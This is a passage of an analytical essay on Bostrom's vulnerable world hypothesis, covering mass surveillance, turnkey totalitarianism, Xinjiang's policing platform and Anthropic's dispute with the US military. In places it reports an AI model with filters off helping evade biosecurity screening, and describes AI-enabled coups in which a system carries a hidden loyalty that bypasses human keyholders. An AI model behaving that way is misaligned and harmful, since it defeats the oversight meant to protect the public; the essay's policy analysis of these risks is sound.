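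In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to the physician Céline Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped the work. The cases show that monitoring a single tool can turn up worrying research. They don't show that any of these users meant to build such weapons or, since the users were scientists, that ordinary people can.

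So AI has probably made known weapons somewhat easier to make. Bostrom's premise requires something a small group can do that would kill hundreds of millions of people, either in one attack or through many separate ones. None of these assessments describes a model that could make this possible. But they cover only the models tested, and the premise is about everything people will ever invent.

### Who would do it

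Sceptics of the next premise point out that terrible attacks hardly ever happen, even though they already look feasible and a few people seem to want them. Perhaps the attacks are harder than they look, the people who want them are incompetent, or ordinary police work is more effective than people think. Any of these would make the danger smaller. Sceptics add that most terrorists want something other than destruction, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. Cults that want the world to end are rarer and have fewer talented people to draw on.

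Bostrom thinks that among billions of people, somebody will do almost anything, however cruel or self-defeating. He cites al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. He also expects the first attack to give other people the idea. But Aum's attempts at biological weapons failed even though it had money and trained scientists, so the example also supports the sceptics. The motive existed, but motive and money were not enough with the technology of the time. If the technology were easy, the sceptics' best explanation for why such attacks have been so rare would no longer apply.

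An obvious response would be to reduce the number of people who want to do such things. Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent reflects how little anyone knows about the weapon. Suppose a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. He considers it roughly as likely that the figure is one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. Devastation on his definition means about 1.23 billion deaths in today's population, which gives:

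| Deaths per successful attacker | Attackers needed for devastation |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,230 |
| 10 million | 123 |
| 100 million | 13 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everybody | 1 |

Halving the 8,200 potential attackers would still leave more than enough for every weapon in the table. The world would have to cut the number of potential attackers by more than 85 per cent to be safe from even the weakest of these weapons, and to zero to be safe from the strongest.

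In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the residual is not a fixed list of people. He thinks it matters how people come to belong to it, and that one important route is oppression. He names the effect after a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

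Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which stronger surveillance creates creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people, who make the world more vulnerable. The state would then presumably call for still more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but his main evidence for it is a novel, and the novel only partly supports it, because Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire who reached the same conclusion through radical environmentalism. Real cases are also mixed, since Aum developed in democratic Japan, while many of al-Qaeda's founders came from authoritarian states.

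By Bostrom's arithmetic, the circle could also do only limited damage at first. If halving the residual takes about 8 per cent off the risk, doubling it adds about 8 per cent, and multiplying it by ten adds about a quarter. But if Ćirković is right, the freedom tag system would make its own task harder, because its operators would have to stop the additional plotters too. With ten times as many attempts a year, they could miss only one in 1.6 million, instead of one in 160,000. Ćirković still grants that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

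### Narrower measures

Bostrom recommends starting with partial solutions. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms could check their staff's backgrounds and monitor their work. Suppliers could find out more about their customers, and governments could require licences for amateur genetic engineering. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, replacing the open sale of DNA synthesis machines. Research funders could ask whether a finding would lower the skill a bioterrorist needs.

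He thinks these measures would cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while. A new weapon might at first need specialist equipment and expertise, so screening the staff of one kind of laboratory would keep it from most people who would misuse it. This might work for a few years, until the technique became easy enough for everybody. Controls on materials do nothing if the ingredients are as common as glass, and controls on information fail if somebody else makes the same discovery. He also points out that existing biosecurity rules concentrate on samples of dangerous organisms, although knowledge and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

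AI models that refuse dangerous requests are a newer partial measure, and testers have already found weak spots. SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters off, for help in evading screening, and the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio repeats a test of 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to catastrophic, to see whether models' behaviour changes after release. Most scores barely moved over a month, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. That change probably helped legitimate users, but it also shows that how readily a model refuses can change without anyone passing a law or announcing a policy.

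Protection can come from several measures combined. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, while governments mostly have to be deterred. The freedom tag is meant to stop lone attackers, so the analysis directly challenges the claim that only universal monitoring would work.

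Several mediocre defences might together do what no single defence could. Together they would have to meet the same standard as the tag, about one failure in 160,000 attempts. Nine independent layers would achieve this if each stopped 74 per cent of the attempts that reached it. In practice the layers would not be independent, because a plotter clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Some of the nine are also meant for states and would not stop an individual.

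### Defence before attack

Another approach, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, is to develop protection before the weapons arrive. He would slow down work on dangerous technologies, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and speed up work on protective ones, such as air filters and disease outbreak monitoring. The order of invention can matter even if people eventually invent everything.

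Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expanded a similar idea into a broader programme in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and the rest for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, including better ventilation and vaccines against disease, and more secure software. He favours this approach partly because people could protect themselves without giving a central authority the control that the freedom tag would give it.

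Nielsen objects that neither man has worked out how to make this profitable. Clean air in a public building protects everyone who enters, including people who paid nothing for it, so markets supply less of it than people need. He suggests new financial instruments, or taxes on technologies that endanger others.

A black ball devastates civilization by default, so a new pathogen would not be a black ball if cheap masks and vaccines already in place could stop it. A defender of Bostrom can therefore say, correctly, that anyone who points to vaccines has merely changed the example. But if whether a ball is black depends on what protection people already have, every good defence makes the vulnerable world hypothesis a little less likely to be true. Bostrom himself says that a vulnerability closes when people can afford adequate protection. The two sides disagree about whether protection will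 keep turning up in time, and he doubts that it will in every case. He mentions nuclear weapons as a threat for which there may never be an adequate defence.

If every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster research shortens the wait between the two, but the antidote still has to be deployed. One person can release a pathogen in a single act, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so the attacker would be well ahead even if both were invented on the same day. Some advocates of faster progress see the shorter wait as a reason to hurry. They add that restrictions can backfire, since peaceful companies would obey a ban on laser enrichment while North Korea ignored it.

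Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, to show which lines of research lead towards danger before anyone pursues them. Such a map could be an alternative to watching everyone, much as a car owner who doesn't know why the engine failed consults a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together instead of installing a sensor on every component. But nobody has anything close to such a map of future technology, and one that marked the dangerous technologies would also help people looking for them. Nielsen worries that merely naming a dangerous technology can help bring it about. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several people who later founded leading AI companies.

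He also asks whether surveillance could be designed much better. Most surveillance systems have put the regime's interests first and had little outside oversight, so he thinks many obvious improvements have never been tried. He wants monitoring that suppresses catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He has not worked out how to do this and says it would take extensive work.

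### When the remedy adds to the risk

Some critics argue that a world surveillance state would be a bad idea even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered, because it would make catastrophe more likely. Governments have carried out many of history's worst massacres and caused many of its famines inside their own borders. A state that had to stay in power to keep watching everyone would have a reason to crush dissent and to hold back inventions, even protective ones, that might help its rivals. It would also want better weapons than anyone else, so it might look for black balls itself.

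Bostrom gives these critics some material. He suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break out of a disarmament agreement. In an endnote he concedes that either of his remedies could in theory increase civilization's total vulnerability, and that leaders with powerful surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions. But the critics are comparing a badly run world state with the present world, whereas the case for the tag assumes a world in which a black ball has already made the present order unlivable. In that world, even a rather bad government might be safer than none. The critics are more convincing about the years before anybody has found a black ball, when the state's dangers would be real and its benefits hypothetical. (The danger that such a state would become a permanent tyranny is a separate objection.)

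In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that as technology makes society more complex and interdependent, society may become so fragile that a combination of ordinary failures could bring it down. He treats this as one way for Bostrom's hypothesis to be true. In a fragile world there might be no plotter to catch, so making everyone wear a camera would not help. It might even hurt, because a monitoring network on which the whole world relied would be another system that could fail everywhere at once.

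### What prediction systems have achieved

Nobody has tested anything like the freedom tag system on a whole population. The closest measured results come from police software designed to predict who will be involved in violence or where crimes will happen.

In 2013 the Chicago police piloted a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), by Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND, compared people on this Strategic Subject List with similar people who were not on it. Being on the list had no detectable effect on a person's chance of becoming a victim of a shooting or homicide, but it made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. This suggests that officers used a list meant for prevention to find suspects.

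Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. That is still nearly 50 times as many as a random list of 426 Chicagoans would have contained, so the algorithm had some predictive power, but it missed more than 99 per cent of the victims.

Predictions about places have not done much better. Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu tested Geolitica's software for *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), published by the news organisation The Markup. They compared 23,631 of its 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a per cent. Sankin and Mattu counted only predictions for places that the police had not patrolled, so the low rate can't be explained by patrols scaring criminals away.

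The same company, then called PredPol, had a more favourable result in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015). George Mohler and colleagues, several of whom had a stake in the company, compared its forecasts with those of human crime analysts in Los Angeles. Patrols that followed the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. A reduction of that size may be worth having for car theft, but it would be useless against weapons that can each destroy a city.

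A supporter of the tag could fairly reply that all these systems make predictions from old records, whereas the tag would show what a plotter was doing as it happened. Recognizing a bomb on a kitchen table should be much easier than predicting months in advance who will build one. The results are therefore strong evidence against preemptive incarceration, which depends on such predictions, and weaker evidence against live monitoring. But they don't support the premise that monitoring would stop nearly all attempts. Bostrom claims only that it could cover a considerable part of the Type 1 range, and he offers no measurements.

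Plotters would also adapt. If they knew that AI was analysing the video, they could try to make a dangerous activity look harmless, and image-recognition systems have often proved easy to fool. People who trusted the system might let vaccines, laboratory checks and other defences lapse, so a single missed plot would do more damage than it would today. The best place for plotters to hide would be among the people doing the watching. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, 28,000 freedom officers chosen at random would almost certainly include none of them, but plotters would have a strong reason to apply for the job.

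## Turnkey totalitarianism

A system that could stop nearly every bomber could also stop nearly every strike, protest and opposition meeting. Bostrom calls this danger turnkey totalitarianism. The finished system would be ready for a tyrant to use immediately, just as a turnkey house is ready for its buyer to move into.

"Turnkey totalitarianism" refers only to the capacity to oppress people. An honest government might never use that capacity, and even a tyranny may end, as East Germany's did in 1989. Critics most fear a tyranny that nobody can undo. Suppose the system had a 10 per cent chance of falling into an abuser's hands, and one in five such takeovers would be permanent. The chance of permanent tyranny would then be 2 per cent, and people could reduce it either by making a takeover less likely or by keeping a way to reverse one.

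### Where the phrase comes from

In 1975 Senator Frank Church was investigating the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic eavesdropping service. The Village Voice's *No Place to Hide* quotes him as saying he knew "the capacity that is there to make tyranny total in America". He wanted the law and proper supervision to keep the country from crossing an abyss "from which there is no return". A College of Wooster website about his committee also quotes his warning that if a dictator ever took charge, there would be "no way to fight back".

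The word "turnkey" comes from William Binney, a mathematician who had helped automate the NSA's eavesdropping. In April 2012 he held his thumb and forefinger close together for a reporter from *Wired* and said, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". The digital rights group EFF (2012) contrasted this with testimony from the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, who told a House subcommittee that the NSA had neither the authority nor the equipment to intercept Americans' emails inside the United States. EFF replied that it had evidence of such equipment at an AT&T building in San Francisco. It also pointed to a Defense Department rule under which the government has "collected" a message only once an employee receives it for use. Under that rule, the NSA could store everybody's messages forever without "collecting" them, and officials could keep denying that they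 used such a system while they continued to build it.

Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the NSA's secrets in June 2013, spoke of "turnkey tyranny". In an interview transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *You're Being Watched* (2013), he said that only policy restrained the agency, so a new leader could "flip the switch", citing "some new and unpredicted threat", and nobody would be able to resist. A black ball would be such a threat, and a leader who cited it might be telling the truth.

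Bostrom quotes a different critic, Julian Sanchez of the libertarian Cato Institute, who replied that month to two defenders of the NSA's collection of phone records. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in every home. For many years, the authorities scrupulously followed the law and switched the cameras on only with a warrant. He argued that the cameras would be hard to dismantle, and too powerful if they fell into the hands of people acting from "panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own secret judgement. Sanchez did not use the word "turnkey". The next day, Salon praised his post in an article titled *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013). Bostrom uses the same phrase right after quoting Sanchez, perhaps by coincidence.

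Bostrom replaces the words "whether or not we have problems with the current use of that system" with an ellipsis. The cut does Sanchez little injustice, because the example of the properly used cameras still makes the same point. But Sanchez states his test most plainly in the omitted words. He thinks people should judge a surveillance system by the power it creates, even if its record so far is good.

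### Why build it before anyone needs it

By Sanchez's test, it would be better not to build the system until somebody finds a black ball. Bostrom thinks waiting that long could be too late. He imagines that a leading biology laboratory published an article last week, and that a blogger chasing page views is now uploading an explanation of how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. The authorities might have only hours or days to respond. The freedom tag system would take many years to build, and winning political support would add to that time.

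He therefore suggests developing the means of surveillance and interception in advance, but at first using them far below their full capacity. The world would be able to defend itself against easily made weapons, and most people would live much as before until an emergency. He admits that even an idle system would bring some of the harms of an active one, and in particular might make oppression more likely.

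Standby works only if somebody gives a warning. If the first person to see the deadly use of the article says nothing and builds the weapon, nobody will know to switch the system on. Much of the apparatus would also have to be in place already, because a government can't distribute eight billion necklaces at short notice. And operators who had never run the AI on live video would not know how many plots it missed or how many innocent people it flagged. They would want regular drills, then perhaps permanent monitoring of a few groups. These are all reasons to leave the system partly on, so a government that accepted Bostrom's argument for standby would find it hard to go no further. The case for never turning the system off gets stronger as the likely warning gets shorter.

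### Several keys

Bostrom first proposes reducing the danger through better design. Under what he calls "structured transparency", the system could operate only with permission from several independent stakeholders. Each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details hidden where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

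Requiring more keyholders to agree makes the system harder for a tyrant to seize but more likely to fail in an emergency. Suppose a would-be tyrant has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each of five keyholders, and each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or being out of reach in a real emergency. If all five must agree, the tyrant succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, but the system fails to start in 23 per cent of real emergencies. If any three are enough, the tyrant's chance rises to 0.9 per cent and the failure rate falls to 0.1 per cent. Requiring three of the five is a good compromise, and this supports Bostrom.

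This safeguard also depends on the five keyholders being independent. If whoever wins an election or a civil war can replace all five, the winner effectively controls every key. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the problem is who appoints the keyholders. It also can't stop a government that owns the cameras from bypassing the keys by running a second cable out of them.

Governments can also stretch rules about what information a decision-maker "legitimately" needs. In the Cato Institute post, Sanchez describes how a law passed soon after the September 2001 attacks let investigators demand records relevant to an investigation. The government then decided that everyone's phone records were relevant, because some would probably matter to a future investigation. One of the law's authors objected. The Justice Department's inspector general separately found "widespread and serious" misuse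 of the FBI's powers over call records, and attempts by superiors to cover it up.

Bostrom concedes much of this in an endnote. People might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, or a design flaw might emerge only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire imitations without the same democratic safeguards.

### A calm start

His second reply is that building the system might make totalitarianism less likely. If the world does nothing, a frightened government may hastily build something worse during a crisis. A careful project begun in calmer times could prevent that.

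The argument for deciding early has some merit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a similar one on the grounds that AI may soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It imagines the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. But MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to use the calm before progress speeds up to prevent concentrations of power, for example by spreading data centres across democratic countries. A worldwide monitoring system would concentrate power even if people built it during that calm.

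A calm project lowers the total risk of tyranny only if a crisis project was likely enough without it. Suppose a calm project carries a 5 per cent risk of tyranny and a crisis project carries 20 per cent. Building calmly then reduces the total risk only if the crisis project otherwise had more than a 25 per cent chance of happening. Someone who puts the chance of a black ball at 5 per cent would need other reasons to expect a crisis project. One such reason is that governments also panic about lesser threats.

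This comparison assumes that a system built in calm times stays as its designers left it. In a crisis, a panicking government could take over the system and suspend its safeguards, as Snowden feared. This would save the government the several years it would need to build a system from nothing.

Bostrom's third reply is that the system might be worth building even if it increased the risk of totalitarianism. This kind of argument is reasonable, since people accept some danger from every police force and army. Whether it holds here depends on the size of the added risk, which AI is likely to increase.

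### Fewer people to refuse

Tyrants have always needed many people to help them. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of some 16 million people, or one for every 180, and it had even more informants. On the earlier estimate of 28,000 officers for the whole world, the freedom tag system would need one officer for every 290,000 people. Even if its AI raised a hundred times as many false alarms, it would need only one for about every 2,900. These figures leave out the people who make the arrests, but in Bostrom's scenario officers can send drones instead.

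A large staff can refuse to cooperate. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces assembled there did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Many armies have fired on crowds, so this check is unreliable, but a ruler has to wonder whether troops will obey an order to shoot.

A shortage of staff also protected people whom the police had no particular reason to watch. In *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that people had expected that the police would not, and for the most part "simply could not", record every movement of a car for a very long time. Sanchez cites this opinion to argue for keeping an overall balance between state control and citizens' freedom. Cheap automated monitoring upsets that balance even if the law stays the same.

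In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to seizures of power. They argue that a small group could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally needs, and they describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally rather than the law. Somebody could plant a secret loyalty in a system that appears to serve everyone. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, persuade and hack. A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in the freedom tag system, because the AI could bypass the lock that the five keyholders guard. Running the system in secret would make the problem worse, since nobody outside the project could inspect the AI for hidden loyalties.

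In another endnote, Bostrom considers an extreme version in which a centralized AI police force could suppress all resistance and robots could replace human workers. A ruler could then kill much of the population without causing a revolt or ruining the economy. He thinks the ruler would often have less reason to do so, because the police would keep the regime safe and the robots would make it rich enough to give everyone a high standard of living. This is only mildly comforting, because people's survival would still depend on the ruler.

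AI could also reduce some abuses. Snowden said that from his desk he could wiretap anyone, including a federal judge, or even the president if he had the president's personal email address. Software that checked every request and kept a permanent record could stop a bored or jealous analyst from doing this. It would do much less to stop the senior officials who decide what the software allows, and replacing staff with AI removes one of the main protections against them.

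Preventive global policing could also make a tyranny harder to end. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian states tended to soften when a leader died, and when their people could see that life was better abroad. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare with their own. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He presented these figures as guesses, and made them before modern AI existed.

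AI might also remove the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a detailed record of a regime's values without copying errors, and keep enforcing them long after its founders were dead. Human heirs reinterpret the values they inherit, but an AI could keep checking its decisions against the original record. MacAskill and Moorhouse list such "value lock-in" separately from the concentration of power. A group could in principle fix the world's values without any one person ruling it, and a dictator might hold great power but fail to make it last.

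### The Xinjiang platform

The closest thing to a working example is in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines personal records with data from cameras, checkpoints and phones. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The Berlin security firm Cure53 reverse-engineered the app to see what information it was designed to collect and what instructions it could send.

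Officials mainly use the app to enter personal details, some as minor as the colour of someone's car, to report anything they find suspicious, and to investigate cases the platform sends them and record the results. Its source code listed 36 types of people to be given special attention, including those who seldom used their front door or who collected money for mosques with "enthusiasm". It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. If a household used too much electricity, the app prompted an official to find out why and offered a menu of possible explanations.

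Little of this required advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that many of the rules were simple conditions, such as that an official should investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. The platform also depended heavily on officials, who had to visit homes and fill in forms. But the app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, so their superiors could see who was slow. Such monitoring weakens the check that a large staff provides, even before machines replace anyone.

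According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in the *China Cables* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", their name for internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. Bostrom's preemptive incarceration would have required a 1 per cent chance that a prisoner would try to destroy a city, whereas the platform's rules concerned phones, travel and religious habits, most of which have nothing to do with violence.

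China created the platform during a campaign against terrorism that followed attacks in 2013 and 2014, including one in which attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station. This fits Bostrom's warning about what governments build in a crisis. The platform also shows how easily a search for plotters can become a search for people the state dislikes, since a camera that can recognize someone assembling a bomb can also recognize someone praying. It does not show that a democracy's standby system would be used the same way, because the Chinese government was already authoritarian and never meant the platform to be idle.

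China said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated". In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, and in August 2024 it said many of the problematic laws and policies remained in place. Most of the leaked documents date from before 2020, so there is little reliable public evidence of how the platform operates now.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

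The United States has had a public argument about who may use AI for mass surveillance. Its military was using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, planning and other work, under contracts that had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, demanded permission for "any lawful use". Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused on the company's behalf in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

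Amodei argues that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, and until recently nobody had time to fit them together, but AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. On this account, much of the apparatus already exists, and the missing part is an AI that will operate it. Amodei does not object to lawful foreign intelligence work, and he accepts that the department makes the military decisions.

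According to Amodei, the department threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove its restrictions. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The department imposed the label in March, under two laws.

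The courts have disagreed about whether the government could make these designations. In August, District Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important military operations. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s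 Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote in late November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department's demand is not evidence that it planned to spy on Americans. Its supporters can ask why an unelected private company should decide how a government may use its lawful powers. Letting software suppliers veto defence policy would create its own accountability problems. But when the staff are machines, the company that makes them is one of the few parties still able to refuse, as the soldiers in Leipzig could.

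That refusal had little practical effect. ABC News notes that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. The specialist news site MeriTalk reports that Judge Lin's ruling does not require the department to keep using Claude, and that an official said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems. These rulings concern what the government may do to a company that refuses to help, and they have not settled whether it may use AI to watch everyone.

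### Weighing the risks

Bostrom's third reply, that the system might be worth some added risk, can be written as a simple test. Build it only if

p·s·C > t·T + K

Here p is the chance of a black ball, s is the share of such disasters the system would prevent, and C is the harm each would do. t is the added chance of lasting tyranny, T is the harm of that tyranny, and K is the cost of running the system. Suppose p is 5 per cent, s is 0.8, C and T are both 1, and K is 0.005. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Subtracting the cost leaves 0.035, so the system is worth building only if it adds less than 3.5 percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny.

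The limit on t moves a great deal when the other figures change:

| Change to the example | Largest acceptable t |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 per cent |
| A black ball is less likely (p = 1 per cent) | 0.3 per cent |
| A black ball is more likely (p = 20 per cent) | 15.5 per cent |
| Narrower measures would stop most disasters anyway (s = 0.3) | 1 per cent |
| Tyranny is five times as bad as devastation (T = 5) | 0.7 per cent |

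There are good reasons to set T above C. Civilization can recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it, whereas a tyranny that lasts a thousand years would harm dozens of generations. But a black ball might kill everybody, and even a bad government may improve. People who weigh these harms differently will disagree about the system even if they accept the same probabilities.

Caplan's guesses suggest that t could be far above 3.5 per cent. His estimate is 5 per cent in general and 25 per cent for a world with one country. With an increase of 20 points and the other figures unchanged, p would have to exceed 26 per cent. This probably overstates the problem. Worlds with one country include those united by a conqueror, while the tag needs only a body strong enough to make every state take part. His estimates also cover a thousand years, and a 26 per cent chance of a black ball over that period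 may not seem excessive.

The example assumes a low running cost. The smallest loss that counts as economic devastation is half of world output for ten years, or five years of output. Running the tag system at 0.91 per cent of output for fifty years would cost nearly half a year's output, about 0.09 of that loss, so K would be about 0.09. This is more than twice the expected benefit of 0.04, so the system would fail the test even if it carried no risk of tyranny. K would be smaller if the disaster also killed a billion people, because the harm would be much greater than the lost output, and a system on standby would cost less. But K should also include harms that don't appear in a budget, such as people becoming guarded and conventional because they believe everything they do is recorded.

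If Bostrom is right that a calm project prevents a worse one, t could be negative, and the system would pass whenever p·s·C was greater than K. But nobody can measure t, and the people most eager to build the system would have a strong incentive to underestimate it.

The designers also can't choose t and s separately. In the example with five keyholders, requiring all five to agree would stop the system from starting in 23 per cent of emergencies. That would cut s from 0.8 to 0.62 and lower the limit on t to 2.6 per cent. The extra keys would still be worth having if they lowered t by more than they lowered the limit. They would do so if the keyholders were independent, but not if one government appointed them all.

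## What could be kept secret: targets, methods, rules or the watcher itself

"Secret policing" can mean detectives in unmarked cars, undercover officers, spy agencies that work under classified rules, or a watcher whose existence is hidden. Few people object to unmarked cars, so it is hard to argue for or against secret policing without first asking what the police are hiding.

### Shallow and deep secrets

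In her 1988 book *Legal Secrets*, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished secrets by whether the person kept in the dark knows that something is being hidden. Suppose a woman's boss held a meeting to discuss her performance. The discussion is a shallow secret if she knows about the meeting but not what anyone said there, and a deep secret if she has no idea that the meeting took place. Scheppele was writing mainly about contracts and other private dealings, but in 1996 the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied her distinction to governments and their citizens.

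Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, finds the distinction between deep and shallow secrets too simple for governments. The state and the public each consist of many people, and a state secret is often deep to some and shallow to others. He therefore measures a secret's depth by how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out.

His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the CIA's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. Telling several Justice Department lawyers would barely change the number of people who know, but it might stop the plot, because assassinating foreign leaders is illegal and the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law. If the president publicly threatened to remove the prime minister "by any means necessary", thousands of people could pool their guesses about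 what he meant. Telling the public everything the day after the killing would hardly make the secret shallower, because by then nobody could influence the decision.

The depth of a secret also depends on how broadly one describes it. Everyone in wartime America knew that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. Gutmann and Thompson count the government's wartime radiation experiments on human subjects as a deep secret, although people knew that there was a war and that the military kept secrets. Pozen explains that this knowledge gave people no real notice that such experiments might be happening. By the same test, a concealed watcher would be a deep secret even though everybody knows that governments use computers to look for terrorists, because that knowledge gives nobody notice that an AI is following them through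 their own phone and making their parcels go missing.

### A ladder of secrecy

Pozen treats depth as a continuous scale. For policing, it helps to mark four levels on it:

1. **Secret targets and methods under public rules.** People know who may watch them, for what purpose and with whose permission. They don't know whether anyone is watching them now, or exactly how.
2. **Secret rules under a known agency.** People know that the agency exists and watches people, but not what it may do.
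3. **A secret agency within a known state.** People know their government, but not that this part of it exists.
4. **A secret governor.** Nobody outside suspects that whoever is enforcing the rules exists.

Applied to four cases, the ladder and Pozen's measures give:

| Case | Level | Who knows there is a secret | What outsiders know | When they learn the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked police car | 1 | Everybody | Everything except which car it is | When it pulls them over |
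| Undercover officer | 1, if the law is public | Everybody, in general terms | That the police use such officers, and under what rules | At a trial, or never |
| Unpublished court interpretation of a surveillance law | 2 | Judges and some officials | The agency and the statute, but not what the court thinks it means | After a leak or declassification |
| Concealed watcher | 3 or 4 | A few insiders, or nobody | Nothing | Never, if it works |

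The first level is possible because the police can often publish a general rule and still hide the details of a particular operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a state fighting a local mafia. If the state announced the date of a raid, the mafiosi would hide that day, but it can openly say that it carries out surprise raids. An undercover officer deceives people much more than an unmarked car does, since they may confide in the officer for years. Undercover work still belongs on the first level if public law settles who may do it and for what purposes.

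But police forces can stretch the word "method" to cover rules. For years many American forces refused to discuss Stingrays, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them. Chicago's police told journalists that they had none, although they had apparently owned one since 2005. In Tallahassee, Florida, the state avoided questions about the device in a robbery case by agreeing to a plea deal. How a Stingray works may be a legitimate secret, but whether the police may use one on protesters, and whether they need a warrant, are questions about rules, so a force that hides the answers has moved to the second level.

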